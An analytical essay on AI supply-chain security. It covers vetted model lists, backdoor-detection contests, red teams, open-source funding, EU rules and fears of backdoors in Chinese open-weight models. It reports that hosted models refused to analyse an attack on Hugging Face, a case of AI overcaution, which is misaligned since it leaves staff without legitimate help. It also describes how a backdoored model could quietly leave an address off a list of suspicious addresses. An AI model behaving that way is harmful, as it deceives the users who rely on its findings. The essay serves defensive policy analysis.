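A supplier can also withdraw a model or refuse a request. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government allowed only citizens to use two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day.

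In July, hosted models refused to analyse an attack on Hugging Face's systems, so its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers instead. This also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an emergency, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

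Running GLM-5.2 themselves would not have protected the staff from hidden behaviour in its weights. A backdoored model could, for example, have left a particular address off its list of suspicious addresses. The staff could guard against this by checking the model's findings against the original records, which they still had.

For a firm with one programmer, a closed model is probably the safer choice, because known criminal attacks through shared models have mostly depended on running a program on the victim's computer. An organisation that can test a model and isolate it from the rest of its systems has more to gain from downloading one.

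### Lists and vetted collections

Lohn wanted the defence and intelligence agencies to list the datasets, models and libraries that critical systems used most. Engineers can't examine everything, so they could use the list to decide where to start. He thought the list would be easier to compile if every project kept an inventory of its components.

The government seems to have made little progress on this. In 2024 NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended monitoring open weights rather than restricting them, but admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that the models were already widely used but that much of this use was "hard to track".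 No agency appears to have published a list, though a classified one may exist.

Lohn also proposed a repository of shared resources that experts had checked, with NIST setting the standards. NIST doesn't appear to run one. CAISI reviews individual models, which takes time. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model's release, and Z.ai released the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, in August. A vetted collection would either lag behind new versions in the same way or accept them with less scrutiny.

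Companies have built partial substitutes, such as NVIDIA's catalogue of signed models. Since 2023 Google has offered customers copies of popular open-source packages that it builds and scans itself. But developers have tended to choose a wide selection over a reviewed one, and Hugging Face, which lets anybody upload a model, is by far the largest hub.

A repository would also be a valuable target, because an attacker who corrupted it would reach the most careful users. Lohn's cheaper suggestion, a public list of critical resources and their hashes, avoids part of this problem because users could check files from any source against it, and an attacker would have to change both the list and the file. But the list would be only as reliable as the experts' examination of the files.

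### Contests and red teams

Lohn's call for detection contests had the clearest results. In 2021, TrojAI was the only contest he could find for detecting attacks on pretrained models, and it used only the simplest image models. TrojAI later produced detectors that work on many known kinds of backdoor. Academic conferences also held contests for finding hidden triggers.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the same approach for ordinary flaws in shared code. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, gave prizes to teams whose AI systems could find and repair flaws in open-source software.

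Red teams attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Lohn wanted agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) to set up red teams that understood the machine learning supply chain. Such a team would try to get a poisoned dataset, model or library into a government system undetected. CAISI's automated hijacking attacks are also a form of red teaming, but they target a finished model through the material it reads. The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023, but it isn't publicly known whether any agency runs supply chain exercises of this kind.

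### Paying for maintenance

Lohn suggested that Congress authorise grants to improve the security of shared libraries, datasets and models. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, later created a programme for the security of open-source projects. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, applied for $1.5 million to build tools that would automatically review every package as it was uploaded.

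The application passed NSF's review, but the foundation announced in October 2025 that it had withdrawn. NSF's conditions would have barred it from running any programme that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion, and would have let the government reclaim money already spent. A few months later, Anthropic agreed to give the foundation the same amount over two years, with a focus on security.

The first attack on LiteLLM came in March 2026, so the tools would hardly have been ready in time. A large company that depends on Python still paid for work that benefits everybody, which the theory of free riding allows. But the sum was tiny compared with what such companies earn, and they could stop paying at any time. Other governments also contribute, including Germany's, which has paid maintainers of widely used open-source software through its Sovereign Tech Fund since 2022.

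Money can pay for code review, tests and secure release systems, but it is less clear whether funding can ensure that maintainers are trustworthy. Lohn wanted the grants to help identify trusted contributors. Jia Tan, who planted a backdoor in XZ after years of useful work on it, would probably have been identified as one.

### Guidance and law

American guidance on shared components is mostly voluntary. In May 2025 the NSA, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in other countries published advice on protecting the data used in AI systems. They recommended recording where data comes from and using hashes and signatures to detect changes. They also warned about lapsed domains in lists of web links, a problem Carlini and colleagues had described two years earlier.

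Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models on the EU market, including open models, to publish a summary of their training data that lists the main websites they collected text from. If a developer later learned that one of those websites had served poisoned text, they could use the summaries to identify which models to suspect. The summaries wouldn't reveal a few planted comments on an otherwise ordinary site.

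Makers of free, open models don't have to prepare all the technical documentation that the Act requires of others, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The exemption spares volunteers paperwork, but firms building on a free model may get less information about it. The Act will also require makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to guard against poisoned data and poisoned pretrained components. That requirement had not taken effect by late 2026.

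The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software more generally, will require companies that sell software or connected devices to check the outside components they use, including free ones, and keep an inventory of them. Its main requirements take effect in December 2027. Volunteers who publish code without selling it are exempt. This puts the responsibility on companies that profit from shared code, and penalizing them is less likely to discourage sharing than penalizing volunteers.

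### Targets that should be off limits

Lohn hoped that governments would agree not to attack certain shared resources, though no such agreement appears to exist. He suggested starting with datasets and models for self-driving cars, because the victims of an attack would mainly be civilians.

In 2015 government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations that states should protect supply chains and try to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". The agreement was voluntary and did not prevent the SolarWinds attack, which probably came from Russia. A narrower agreement about datasets would be at least as hard to enforce, because investigators might not be able to tell whether bad data was added deliberately, let alone by whom.

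### Who makes the models and who distributes them

Lohn's last recommendation was for the United States to keep its dominance in creating and distributing shared resources, because this made them more likely to be trustworthy. By at least one measure, the country has since lost its lead in creating them. Longpre and colleagues found that American developers had over 60% of model downloads before late 2022. In the year to August 2025, American developers had 15.8% of downloads of models less than a year old, and Chinese developers had 17.1%.

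The difference between those two shares is small, and individuals without a stated affiliation and international online groups together accounted for more than half of the downloads. One of those groups, lmstudio-community, repackages other people's models, so the figures don't show how many of the downloaded models were originally Chinese. Counts of adapted models also suggest a large Chinese role. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face, with over 100,000 derivatives.

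Distribution has changed much less. Lohn feared that China would build a rival to GitHub and that developers would start getting their files from it. China has model hubs, but they are much smaller than Hugging Face, an American company. CAISI got its copy of a Chinese model from Hugging Face.

### Whether Chinese models are a threat

The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, despite official warnings, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that the Chinese models will be harder to remove, because people download them, adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also warn that the models may behave in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

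The committees are right that this is possible. Research on backdoors supports them, and the Chinese government has more power over its companies than most governments do. A developer's choices can also affect a model's answers without a hidden trigger. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. But nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a planted backdoor in a popular Chinese model, and a large developer would risk its whole business if researchers found one.

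As part of their case, the committees also describe an attacker who used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026. The attack is a reason to worry about powerful open models from any country, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek's models work against their users' interests, because the user was the attacker. A rule against using Chinese models in American systems would not have stopped the attack.

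The committees also fear dependence. They say Chinese companies sell at a loss with state support, and that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. This resembles the Huawei case, except that a firm that has downloaded a model can keep running it without the maker's help. It would lose only future versions, though these matter because the field changes every few months.

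Companies that use Chinese models say they can manage the risk. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, said in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected." This addresses the worry that Alibaba could read customers' messages or change the model without notice, but not the worry about a backdoor, which would be in the weights wherever they ran.

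Some critics see the warnings as an attempt to protect American companies. Gao and Huang (2026) make this argument in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They accuse the United States of spreading "fear, uncertainty and doubt" and predict that it will mainly damage its own innovation and reputation. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the prediction has some support, because the committees themselves found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that matches Chinese models on price and performance.

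The American and Chinese governments have begun to pull back from openness. In July 2026, Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* said the Trump administration would almost certainly add more Chinese technology companies to a trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the administration had not added any for allegedly copying American models. Zhou expected narrower measures, such as limits on what the government buys.

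China's commerce ministry has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and "world-leading" language models could also face limits abroad. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba has released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. If other Chinese developers do the same, the United States could regain its lead in open models without producing better ones, and users everywhere would have fewer open models to choose from.

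The House committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek's technology. A wider ban would be easy to apply to a model with Qwen in its name, but harder to apply to products built on such a model. Cursor based its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, and many smaller developers don't record which model they started from. To enforce the ban, agencies would need the kind of component inventory that Lohn wanted in 2021.
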